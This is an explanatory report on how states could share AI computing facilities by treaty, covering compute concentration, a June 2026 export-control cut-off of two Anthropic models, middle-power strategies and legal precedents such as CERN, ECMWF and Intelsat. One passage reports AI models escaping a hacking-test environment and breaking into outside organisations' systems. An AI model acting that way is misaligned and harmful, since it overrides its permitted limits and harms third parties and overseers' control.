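# Sharing Computing Infrastructure by Treaty: Access Guarantees and Limits on National Vetoes

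## Why access and vetoes matter when states share computers

A shared computing facility is one or more data centres that several states pay for and use under common rules. European governments have shared costly technical equipment by treaty since 1954, when twelve of them founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some governments and researchers now want to do the same for artificial intelligence, because the machines that train the most capable AI models cost billions of dollars and American and Chinese companies control most of them.

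Sharing computers lowers each state's costs, but a state that helps pay for machines abroad depends on other states for access to them. Its partners may outvote it, the partner hosting the machines controls the site, and a government outside the arrangement may control the supply of chips. A treaty can reduce these risks by guaranteeing access and limiting vetoes. An access guarantee gives a member a legal right to a stated amount of computing time on stated terms. A veto is one state's power to stop a decision or a delivery on its own.

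### What compute is, and why training concentrates it

Compute is the processing capacity that people use to train and run AI models and other large programs. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a project at the frontier (the most capable models of the day) needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At that price, a hundred thousand H100s cost $3.4 billion, excluding land, power and cooling. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading accelerators, most of them in Taiwan.

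Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on very large amounts of data until the model performs well. It costs the same whether five million people later use the model or five hundred million. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, costs more as requests increase. A country can therefore serve its own users from its own data centres and add machines as demand rises, but it must pay for training all at once. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, bases its case for pooling on this difference. It projects that the hardware for a leading training cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $20 billion in 2028.

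Computing is also concentrated for a physical reason. During training, the chips constantly exchange partial results, so one slow link can hold up all the others. The usual solution has been to pack identical chips together and keep them in near-perfect synchrony, as Douillard (2026) explains in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, which presents a Google DeepMind method for getting round the problem. Newer methods let distant sites work on the same model while communicating much less. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a very large run spread over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network and concludes that it would be technically feasible.

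With distributed training, no single member of a group of states has to host everything. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for RAND, find that it would ease Europe's shortage of power at any one site and the difficulty of political coordination, though it adds no chips. Someone must still decide whose training run goes ahead, because a large one can occupy every site at once for weeks.

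### How unevenly states hold it

Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of global AI compute at about 75 per cent, the Chinese share at 15 and the EU's at 5. The first two figures come from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large GPU clusters. Newer estimates are similar, except that China's share looks smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to cover compute delivered since 2022, including chips made in China, and gives 72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026) still reported 5 per cent for Europe as a whole in October 2026.

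China's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on the unit of measurement. *Compute Forecast*, by the forecasting project Europe 2031, puts it at around 11 per cent by electrical power but only about 5 per cent by chip performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that operational capacity at the start of 2026 was about 123,000 H100-equivalents in Europe (one unit is the computing power of one H100 chip) and roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Stanford HAI's yearly AI index (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so counts of individual sites evidently miss most of the chips. The ratio of about eleven to one between the United States and Europe is therefore probably more reliable than either number. Based on planned projects, it would narrow to about six to one by 2030.

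Middle powers, states with real AI resources but too few to match the United States or China on their own, are weak on any of these measures. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known cluster in operation.

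Ownership matters as well as location, because a data centre in one country often belongs to a company from another. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A shared facility can also fall behind quickly, because the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that pace holds, a facility that equals the record when states sign a treaty will have about a tenth of the record capacity two years later.

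### The June 2026 withdrawal of two models

Until 2026, the danger of a government cutting off foreign users of AI was discussed mostly in scenario papers. On 9 June that year, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave a small number of partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Export controls are national laws that require a licence to send goods, software or services abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees.

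The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

The two sides disagreed about the reason for the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as the makings of a cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the technique exposed only minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Foreign customers had no part in the dispute and could not read the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted in the days after the order that the government had published neither its text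 nor its legal basis.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under restriction. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Ordinary users abroad had gone without it for nearly three weeks. Washington and the company settled the terms between themselves. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the Commerce Secretary lifted the restrictions after Anthropic accepted a list of security conditions. OpenAI faced similar pressure that month. It confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted, according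 to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

This episode cut off access to models rather than data centres. Nobody seized a machine or stopped a chip delivery, and no state lost computing time in a facility it had helped to build. It is still relevant to shared computing because it showed that a government with legal authority over an operator can end foreign use within hours without touching the hardware. It also showed that a rule against some users can shut out all of them when the operator cannot tell them apart. A shared facility that cannot separate one member's work from another's would have the same weakness.

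The precedent's reach is uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls it the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model, and doubts that remote use of software counts as an export under the existing rules. The same doubt might apply to rented computing time. But courts take months to settle such doubts, and the users in June lost access the same evening.

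### Five ways to stop another state's use

One of the five ways a state can stop another state from using a computer is to direct the company that operates it, as Washington did in June. The state does not need a seat on any council to do this, but the company must be subject to its law. That may depend on where the company has its headquarters, its staff or its parent company.

The most familiar way for a state to block a proposal is to vote against it, but this works only where the rules require that state's consent. For example, every EU member state must agree to the EU's long-term budget, and a change to the revenue side also needs ratification in each country, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists among the obstacles to jointly funding AI infrastructure.

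A state can also withhold money without casting a vote. The machines will keep running if the other members can cover the electricity, but they will become outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading accelerator and the last frontier model trained on it. A facility that misses one round of purchases because a large member did not pay may soon be useless for the work it was built to do.

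The host state, where the facility stands, has more direct means. It issues the building permits and controls the grid connection, and the building is within reach of its police and courts. It can exert pressure through delay alone, without refusing anything outright, because delay is expensive. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that starting a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, over 5 per cent of its total value. This power helps explain why, as Brookings observes, European states compete over where the machines go.

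The states that control the chip supply may not be members. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, has 44 investors from Japan and elsewhere and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings points out that the cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction because the US government can attach licence conditions to such chips. Refusing a licence stops the next delivery but normally leaves installed chips working, so it hurts new or growing facilities most.

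Better voting rules deal with only one of these powers. A state that gives up its veto in the council may still host the machines, withhold payment or give orders to the operator, so the other states would be unwise to treat the concession as full protection.

### A vote without access, and access without a vote

A negotiator has to secure computing time and voting power separately, as an invented case shows. Three states, Arden, Belmar and Corrin, build a facility with 10,000 accelerators in Arden. They vote according to what they paid, with Arden holding 45 per cent of the votes, Belmar 30 and Corrin 25. Each quarter their council allots the computing time by a simple majority of votes, and the treaty guarantees no state a minimum. A fourth state, Dunmore, is not a member but has a five-year contract for 1,000 of the accelerators, which it can enforce before an arbitrator.

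Arden and Corrin decide to train a large model together and vote to give themselves the other 9,000 accelerators for three months. Belmar votes against the plan and loses by 70 to 30, so it gets no computing time in those months even though it paid for nearly a third of the facility. Dunmore, which has no vote, continues to run its hospital software as before. Later, the council replaces the chips with a type that Dunmore's software cannot use, and Dunmore cannot stop the change because the council does not need its consent.

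A veto would have let Belmar stop the joint training run, but it would not have given Belmar any computing time. The machines would have stood idle until all three states agreed, and Arden or Corrin could have blocked Belmar's own plans in return. Belmar would have done better with a clause that gave it 2,700 accelerators, 30 per cent of the members' total, whatever the council decided about the rest. Even then, the clause would have been of little use if Arden cut the power.

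No treaty-based shared facility for frontier AI is known to be operating as of early December 2026. The closest equivalents are the public supercomputers of EuroHPC, a body that the EU and participating states set up under EU law. One of them, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000 GPUs, at the bottom of the range that Epoch AI gives for frontier projects. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven much larger "gigafactories", backed by up to €10 billion of EU and national money. In September the French president, Emmanuel Macron, invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment, as GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reported from the week of the UN talks. The latest European step, which enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* covered in early December, is a promise by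 eight companies, including Airbus, ASML and Siemens, to work on joint AI projects, but it gives no state a right to computing time.

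## Deciding whether to share, and with whom

Before a government negotiates over votes and computing time, it has to decide whether a shared facility is worth having. It could instead buy AI services from abroad, run openly published models, build its own facility, sign an access deal with a supplier country, or join a grouping led by the United States or China. Most governments will combine several of these options, but money and skilled staff are scarce, so a large commitment to one usually leaves less for the others.

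### Buying, borrowing and building alone

Foreign AI services cost little at the start and include models that few countries could build. Leicht, who writes on AI strategy for middle powers, thinks most countries should import the best models rather than try to match them. He thinks only the United States and China have the capital, energy, chips and talent to stay at the frontier. He argues that companies with weaker AI will lose business to foreign rivals, that ministries without good AI may be overwhelmed by machine-written filings and legal challenges, and that attackers will have models close to the best.

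Ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable for this purpose, because AI companies often change their prices and products. Leicht instead recommends "compute for access" deals, which are long-term framework agreements between a government and large developers. These deals are linked to data-centre projects and set terms for public bodies and private firms. He considers the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal the closest example, though it has stalled. A country should be able to switch suppliers if prices rise, and should buy from providers in several places to guard against shortages. He offers only partial protection against a complete cut-off, through secure national data centres for the most sensitive work and a weaker developer in an allied country, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback.

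A contract with Anthropic would not have prevented the June 2026 cut-off, because the US government ordered it. A promise from Washington might have helped, but a single middle power has little to bargain with.

Open models avoid part of this problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and no government can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) argues that developing countries can get most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost by adapting open models to national languages, legal systems, farming and health care. He cites Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers published the training data and methods as well as the weights. Open models are also improving. *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral) reported that Kimi K3, which the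 Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, came close to the leading American models on benchmarks.

However, the developer of an open model doesn't have to publish the next version. Leicht doubts that Chinese companies will keep giving away their best work once other countries depend on it. An open model also needs computers to run on, so it reduces the need for joint training but not the need for data centres.

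A state that builds alone has no partners to outvote it. Among the middle powers, South Korea has probably gone furthest in building alone. Brookings reports that the country's science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. The Korean models do not equal the best from either country. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller national efforts have had trouble finding users and staying independent. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the French market in July 2025, and the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo, a Finnish company that had used publicly funded supercomputers.

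### The Oxford blueprint

The most detailed case for pooling is the Oxford blueprint of November 2025, which the previous section used for its figures on computing power. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", can build frontier models together but not separately. They compare four strategies:

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
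|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly: several months behind, and suppliers can restrict access | No: suppliers can deny service | Yes: low initial cost, but lasting dependence |
| Adopt open models | No: more than six months behind | Partly: some foreign dependence remains | Yes: low direct cost |
| Back national champions | Partly: fragmented efforts fall behind | Partly: may need foreign owners | No: each country pays for the same infrastructure |
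| Form a multinational partnership | Yes: pooled resources and selective development | Yes: joint control and guaranteed access | Yes: shared costs |

Only the partnership gets a "yes" on competitiveness and sovereignty, and it ties with imported and open models on cost. The comparison is uneven, though, because the first three rows describe strategies that countries already follow, with known faults, while the fourth describes a plan. Abecassis and colleagues adapted the table from the Airbus proposal, whose August 2025 version had a less favorable row for joint projects. That row marked research consortia, including proposals for a "CERN for AI", as uncompetitive because they have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital.

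Tan and colleagues therefore want a company like Airbus, not a research body. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, created Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers. Each country specialised in part of the aircraft, and governments supplied finance and early orders. In the AI version, companies and laboratories such as Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's RIKEN would share computing power and the expensive first stage of training. National bodies would then adapt the models to local needs and run them in local data centres. The company would first build demand for existing open models, rather than attempt a $2 billion frontier model as its first product.

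The blueprint is more ambitious. It proposes a few core sites with other data centres linked to them, joint spending on expert-labelled data, and a campaign to bring researchers home. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people from these countries who now work for American companies and may not want to leave.

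The partnership would avoid computers located outside its members' territory or owned by foreign companies, but it would still depend on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that enough computing power means, in practice, American-made GPUs, and that their plans for European data centres assume continued access to them. The "guaranteed access" in their table therefore covers the models and machines that members already have, but not the next generation of chips.

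### What it would cost

The blueprint's projections, in billions of dollars, are for a single training run and a single cluster:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Hardware for a leading cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Abecassis and colleagues apply past growth rates to the costs of two systems built by the American company xAI. They start with $480 million for training Grok 4 and multiply by 2.4 each year, so the 2028 figure is $480 million × 2.4³, or about $6.6 billion. For clusters, they start with the $3 billion of hardware behind Grok 3 and multiply by 1.9 each year. The cost of a training run already includes a share of the hardware, so a finance ministry that added the two rows together would count some hardware costs twice.

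These figures are for single projects, and a leading laboratory may carry out several a year. The training figures also leave out salaries. Other forecasts are much higher. According to the blueprint's notes, Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, about four to nine times the projection for that year. The table is probably closer to the minimum cost of entry than to the full cost of staying at the frontier.

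American companies can pay such sums many times over. According to Brookings, analysts expect Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, and much of the rest will go toward serving paying customers rather than training models.

The EU's gigafactory programme is the closest thing to a middle-power budget. In February 2025 the EU announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The July 2026 tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, about half of which would come from the EU budget, and aims to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The total of €30 billion (about $35 billion) is a twentieth of what the five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. The programme is also behind the blueprint's timetable, which assumed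 five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027.

If seven sites divided the €30 billion equally, each would get about $5 billion, which is too little for the leading cluster that the blueprint projects for 2026, even before paying for buildings and power. Together they could afford the cluster projected for 2028 and have money left over. The tender gives Europe a good reason to make the sites work together, but their owners may not agree. Private investors would provide two thirds of the money, and many would presumably rather rent out their chips than reserve them for a joint training run.

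### Whether pooling is worthwhile

Leicht thinks a joint attempt at the frontier would probably waste money. The most ambitious middle-power projects promise to reach the capacity the United States had a year earlier, while American companies keep building. He also worries that such a project would fail slowly, and that ministers who had spent hundreds of millions on it would keep waiting for results and put off the access deals they needed.

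Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership does not need to match American spending. China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the leading models with much less money, and a partnership could concentrate on neglected areas such as reliability. Even a failed attempt would leave trained staff, data and infrastructure. But they also say that only models competitive with the frontier would free members from dependence, so by their own standard a good but less competitive model would not be enough.

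The June cut-off moved Leicht closer to their position. In *The Moonshot*, written days after the order, Leicht (2026) still preferred access deals but conceded that sceptics had dismissed joint frontier development too readily and that it might become the only option. The disagreement now depends largely on how much worse off a country is with the second-best models and how often Washington will interrupt access to the best ones, both of which are uncertain.

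Leicht's objection is much weaker against a shared facility that mainly runs models, because a hospital network using an open model does not need the world's largest cluster. Leicht himself says that having enough domestic computing power to run models protects a country from shortages, though he warns about the expense.

Brookings agrees that middle powers should pool resources but wants them to concentrate on industrial AI, such as robots and control systems for factories, power grids, railways and hospitals. American companies are less dominant in this field, and European and Japanese manufacturers have data that outsiders cannot easily copy. China is the stronger competitor, with 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends focusing on critical services where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price. This focus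 is probably a better use of a modest shared facility than a race to build general models. However, Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions.

Some advocates of AI safety oppose a joint laboratory because they think it distracts from a treaty. They think governments would most likely fund a laboratory that stays two or three generations behind the leading companies and does nothing to restrain them. They would rather have binding limits on dangerous AI first, then an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These advocates argue that more research does little good when what is lacking is enforcement and political will.

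A government could support both, and some proposals combine them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed four institutions that would reinforce one another. National regulators would check large training runs, and an international agency would certify the regulators. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would deny advanced chips to countries without certified rules. The fourth would be a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, which the agency could oversee.

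Stauffacher adds that most countries will reject limits on extreme risks unless they also gain access to the technology, including through regional computing facilities. But he warns that a country trying to train frontier models may become less willing to accept outside safety limits. That warning applies far more to a joint laboratory racing to catch up than to shared computers used to run and adapt existing models.

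Safety can also be a reason to pool. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, describes how models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. European users of American models had no say in how the companies ran these tests. Members of a partnership could set the rules for training and testing their own models.

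Hatz, who also co-wrote the Oxford blueprint, and Andersson Lipcsey admit that joint ownership would not automatically make a developer cautious. The members would also control only their own laboratory, and the July incidents happened in American ones. A partnership might set an example or gain influence in negotiations, but it would not replace inspections of other developers.

These arguments support a shared facility for running and adapting models more clearly than they support a joint attempt to build frontier models. The facility would need less money and would remain useful even if American companies pulled further ahead. A group could start with that and decide on large training runs later, as long as the treaty does not commit every member to pay for them.

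### A small founding group or an open one

Most supporters of pooling would start with a few members. Tan and colleagues recommend "four labs, not twenty", because the organisation would have to act as quickly as a single laboratory. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose a 36-month programme in which a small coalition would build jointly owned infrastructure, with pilots in green energy trade, the valuation of nature and biosecurity monitoring. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey would start with a small group and admit more countries once common institutions were working.

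Leicht would start with a small group because members might leave. The United States could offer one of them data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving, and the departure would hurt most if the others had built their plans around that country's contribution. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because of their ties to Washington. He sees the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. Countries that joined later would pay a higher price. He suggests that members hold the group together by committing most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they cannot easily take back.

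If each of the EU's 27 member states kept its own say over money and sites, a group of three that included the EU would need 29 governments to agree. The founders should therefore decide at the start whether the EU joins as one member or a few of its states join separately.

An open organisation gains legitimacy and members, and a discussion forum can add a member with little burden on the others. But a computing facility has a fixed number of chips at any time, so each newcomer with a right to computing time leaves less for the others until its money buys more machines. It makes sense to let any qualifying state apply, but to start its access only when the hardware it has paid for is ready.

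Governments and analysts have proposed different partners. Brookings would bring together Europe, Japan and South Korea, but Leicht expects Japan and South Korea, among others, to stay out. In September, Macron invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states. None of these groups had opened public treaty negotiations by early December 2026.

### Whether to admit a superpower

Bringing in the United States would solve the problems of money and chips, and Belfield makes the best case for it. An allied project would spread a cost that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It would combine American companies with Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, and British and Canadian researchers. He also thinks rivals would fear it less than a purely American project, because having so many partners would make it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret. He ranks the allied project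 above both private and national ones on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility.

Allies would have to give up control in exchange for access. Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per state or by votes weighted by contribution, but expects the US government to reject all three because it would fear deadlock or being outvoted. He thinks it would more likely make the decisions itself after informing or consulting its allies. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security services. Allies would use the finished models remotely or through licensed bodies in their own countries.

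They could still complain or leave, which Belfield hopes would give them some influence. But if they left, the machines they had helped pay for would stay on American soil. He thinks they could also gain influence by threatening to build a rival project without Washington, though he calls that a distant second best because East Asian allies rely on American military protection.

For a middle power that wants guaranteed access, such a project has the same weakness as buying American services, though the terms might be better. A safer arrangement would keep the superpower out of the governing council and deal with it as a supplier or research partner. The Oxford blueprint would make this possible because it allows different levels of participation. The facility would still need American chips, but the United States would not also control the building and the council's votes.

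China offers a forum with much wider membership. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the launch the next day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, but no major Western democracy. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

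WAICO appeals to developing countries for practical as well as political reasons. China promised them 5,000 training and research places over five years, according to aicentral. At the same conference, Huawei showed an 8,192-chip computing cluster that works without American semiconductors, which may interest governments that fear US export controls.

WAICO's functions include helping to build AI skills and capacity, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and joint work on open-source AI (Magliveras, 2026). None of these involves running a shared computer or gives a member a right to computing time. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A government seeking computing power through WAICO would need a separate agreement with China or another supplier,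 and should find out how the Council votes before joining.

Joining one group may also rule out joining another. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June 2026 after initial objections from France. According to Brookings, Reuters reported on 14 August on a draft US State Department letter telling recipients that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was WAICO, and Kazakhstan had signed up to both.

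The undated letter may never become policy. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it, and the department declined to comment. But the wording does not mention China, and Brookings points out that it could also cover a project among middle powers. Europe, Japan and South Korea, the partners Brookings proposes, have all signed Pax Silica. They would be wise to find out whether Washington considers a shared computing facility "duplicative" before ordering chips for it.

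## Choosing the legal form

Once the founding states have chosen their partners, they have to decide what kind of body to create. That decision settles who owns the machines and what a member can demand if the others turn against it. It also affects how soon the group can order chips. Governments have used five forms for shared technology, and two of the examples below share the first:

| Form | Example | Who owns the equipment | What a member can claim |
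|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | CERN | The organisation | A vote, and a part in the research programmes it pays for |
| Treaty organisation | ECMWF, the European weather centre | The organisation | Forecasts, and a share of the computing capacity |
| Treaty plus operating agreement | Intelsat, a satellite network | The organisation, in which investors hold shares | Satellite capacity on the same terms as other users |
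| Regulatory agency | IAEA | Mostly its members | Help with peaceful nuclear projects, under inspection |
| Body under EU law | EuroHPC | The body, alone or with partners | Computing time in proportion to payment |
| Company under public supervision | The EU's planned gigafactories | A private consortium, sometimes jointly with EuroHPC | The computing time it has paid for |

### CERN and open science

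Politicians who want a shared European AI laboratory tend to mention CERN. *CERN for AI*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, opens with European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's proposal for a research council that would pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN".

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) set up an organisation with a simple structure. Each member state has one vote on the Council and may send up to two delegates. The Council sets policy, approves the research programmes and adopts the budget. A Director-General runs each laboratory, and the staff may not take instructions from any government. The organisation has legal personality in every member state, so it can build and run accelerators in its own name.

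Each member state chooses which programmes to join, including at least one from the basic programme, and pays only for those. A computing treaty could borrow this rule, letting some members pay for large training runs while others pay only for machines that run existing models.

CERN is good evidence that European states can jointly build and run equipment that none of them would buy alone. But CERN does open science. Its convention bars it from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Governments also seldom compete to sell what particle physicists find.

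### What the IAEA does

The Statute of the IAEA created an agency with a much wider membership and a different purpose. All members meet once a year in a General Conference, which approves the budget. A Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions, and a Director General heads the staff. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology to sit on the next Board, along with the most advanced member from each region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects another 22. A similar designation rule for AI would in practice give the United States and China permanent seats.

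The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, sets safety standards and carries out inspections. Its inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material. This power covers only the agency's own projects and cases where states have asked for safeguards. If a state breaks its commitments, the agency's Board reports it to the UN Security Council. If the state then fails to correct the breach, the Board can stop assistance and call for the return of materials.

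The drafters had also expected the agency to handle nuclear material. A member that put material at the agency's disposal would have to deliver it to another member on request. The agency would spread its own stores so that no country or region held a large concentration. The same precaution would be sensible for shared computers. The agency is also allowed to acquire its own facilities when existing ones are inadequate or available only on poor terms. In practice it owns little apart from laboratories and a reserve of reactor fuel.

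The IAEA is a useful model for inspecting data centres or setting safety rules for large training runs, but an inspection agency does not provide computing time. A group that also wants computing time would need a second body to own the machines.

### Where both models fail

Commercial use is a problem for both the CERN and IAEA models. Under CERN's publication rule, members would have to give their models and training methods to competitors, an arrangement private investors would be unlikely to fund. The IAEA can charge members for materials and services, but it sets the charges to cover its costs, so private investors would earn no return.

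CERN and the IAEA also depend on keeping civilian and military work apart. CERN does this through its choice of research subject, and the IAEA does it by tracking physical material. Neither method works well for AI. The same model can help a hospital's programmers and find weaknesses in an enemy's network, and copying it leaves no shortfall for an inspector to measure. Some members may not want a ban on military use anyway. The European Union's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC focuses on civilian uses, but it allows cybersecurity work with military value and lets the EU claim computing time for needs essential to its security and defence.

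A computing treaty should also define the facility by its purpose and leave the choice of machines to the council, because the equipment has a short life. CERN's convention, as amended in 1971, lists particular accelerators by their energy. The Council can add new programmes, but any participating state can block it from dropping the original one from the basic programme. This does little harm when a machine stays useful for decades. Chips last about four years, so under the same rule one state could keep the group paying for equipment that nobody else wanted.

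### ECMWF, the closest precedent

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicts the weather up to about two weeks ahead, which takes a very large computer. Nineteen European countries took part in drafting its convention in the early 1970s, for reasons that would fit a computing treaty today. The preamble to the *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) refers to resources beyond what is normally practicable for one country, and to the benefits for Europe's data-processing industry.

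Like CERN, ECMWF has a Council of member states, a Director-General, and committees that advise on science and finance. Thirteen states ratified the original convention. Others joined later, including Italy in 1977 and Estonia in 2020, according to ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol*. There are now 23 members.

The important clause for a computing treaty is in Article 2, which obliges the Centre to give member states "a sufficient proportion of its computing capacity" for their own research, with priority for weather forecasting. The Centre can also sign co-operation agreements with non-members, but another clause allows only public agencies of member states to receive computing capacity under those agreements.

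The convention still falls short of an access guarantee because it doesn't state an amount. The Council decides what is sufficient, using a formula that it can change. A member that thinks its share is too small can take the Centre to arbitration, and the tribunal's decision is binding. The Centre cannot block the case by refusing to name an arbitrator, since the president of the International Court of Justice would then choose one. But the only standard the arbitrators could apply is the word "sufficient". A computing treaty could keep this arbitration procedure and state the guaranteed amount in the clause.

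ECMWF also deals better with ageing equipment. Its Council decides on expensive purchases, so the Centre can replace a supercomputer without touching the convention.

The comparison with ECMWF is weakest on what members want from the machine. ECMWF's members all want good forecasts first and time for their own research second, and the Centre can send the same forecast to every member. In an AI facility, each member's own work might be the main reason for joining, and an hour that one state uses is unavailable to the others. ECMWF shows that states can share a supercomputer by treaty for half a century, but it has probably never faced as much competition for computing time as a shared AI cluster would.

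### Intelsat's two agreements

Intelsat is a better guide for a business shared by governments. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, recommends the Intelsat model as a complement to the CERN model because companies will probably use advanced AI mainly for commercial purposes. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite network. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

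The permanent constitution that governments later negotiated for Intelsat consists of two agreements. States made the political promises in the main agreement (1971). Each state then either signed a separate Operating Agreement itself or chose a public or private telecommunications body to sign it. The signatories of the Operating Agreement provided the capital and were paid for its use.

The states met in an Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy and long-term aims. The investors met in a Meeting of Signatories, which set general rules for charges and for allotting satellite capacity. A Board of Governors and an executive body ran the network. No organ could delay or interfere with another's work unless the agreements allowed it, so a diplomatic quarrel in the Assembly was less likely to hold up the purchase of a satellite.

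Dividing the rules between a treaty and an operating agreement would suit a computing facility. The treaty could contain the promises that should last, such as guaranteed access and the right to arbitration. Prices and technical standards could go into the operating agreement, which the investors could amend themselves. Negotiators should place each promise carefully, because a member's guaranteed share of computing time would be much weaker in the operating agreement, which is easier to change.

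The Intelsat agreement only partly solved the problem of military use. It excluded military purposes from specialised services but put no such limit on ordinary telephone and data traffic. Armed forces built separate satellite systems, and states that share computers could likewise keep their most secret work on national machines.

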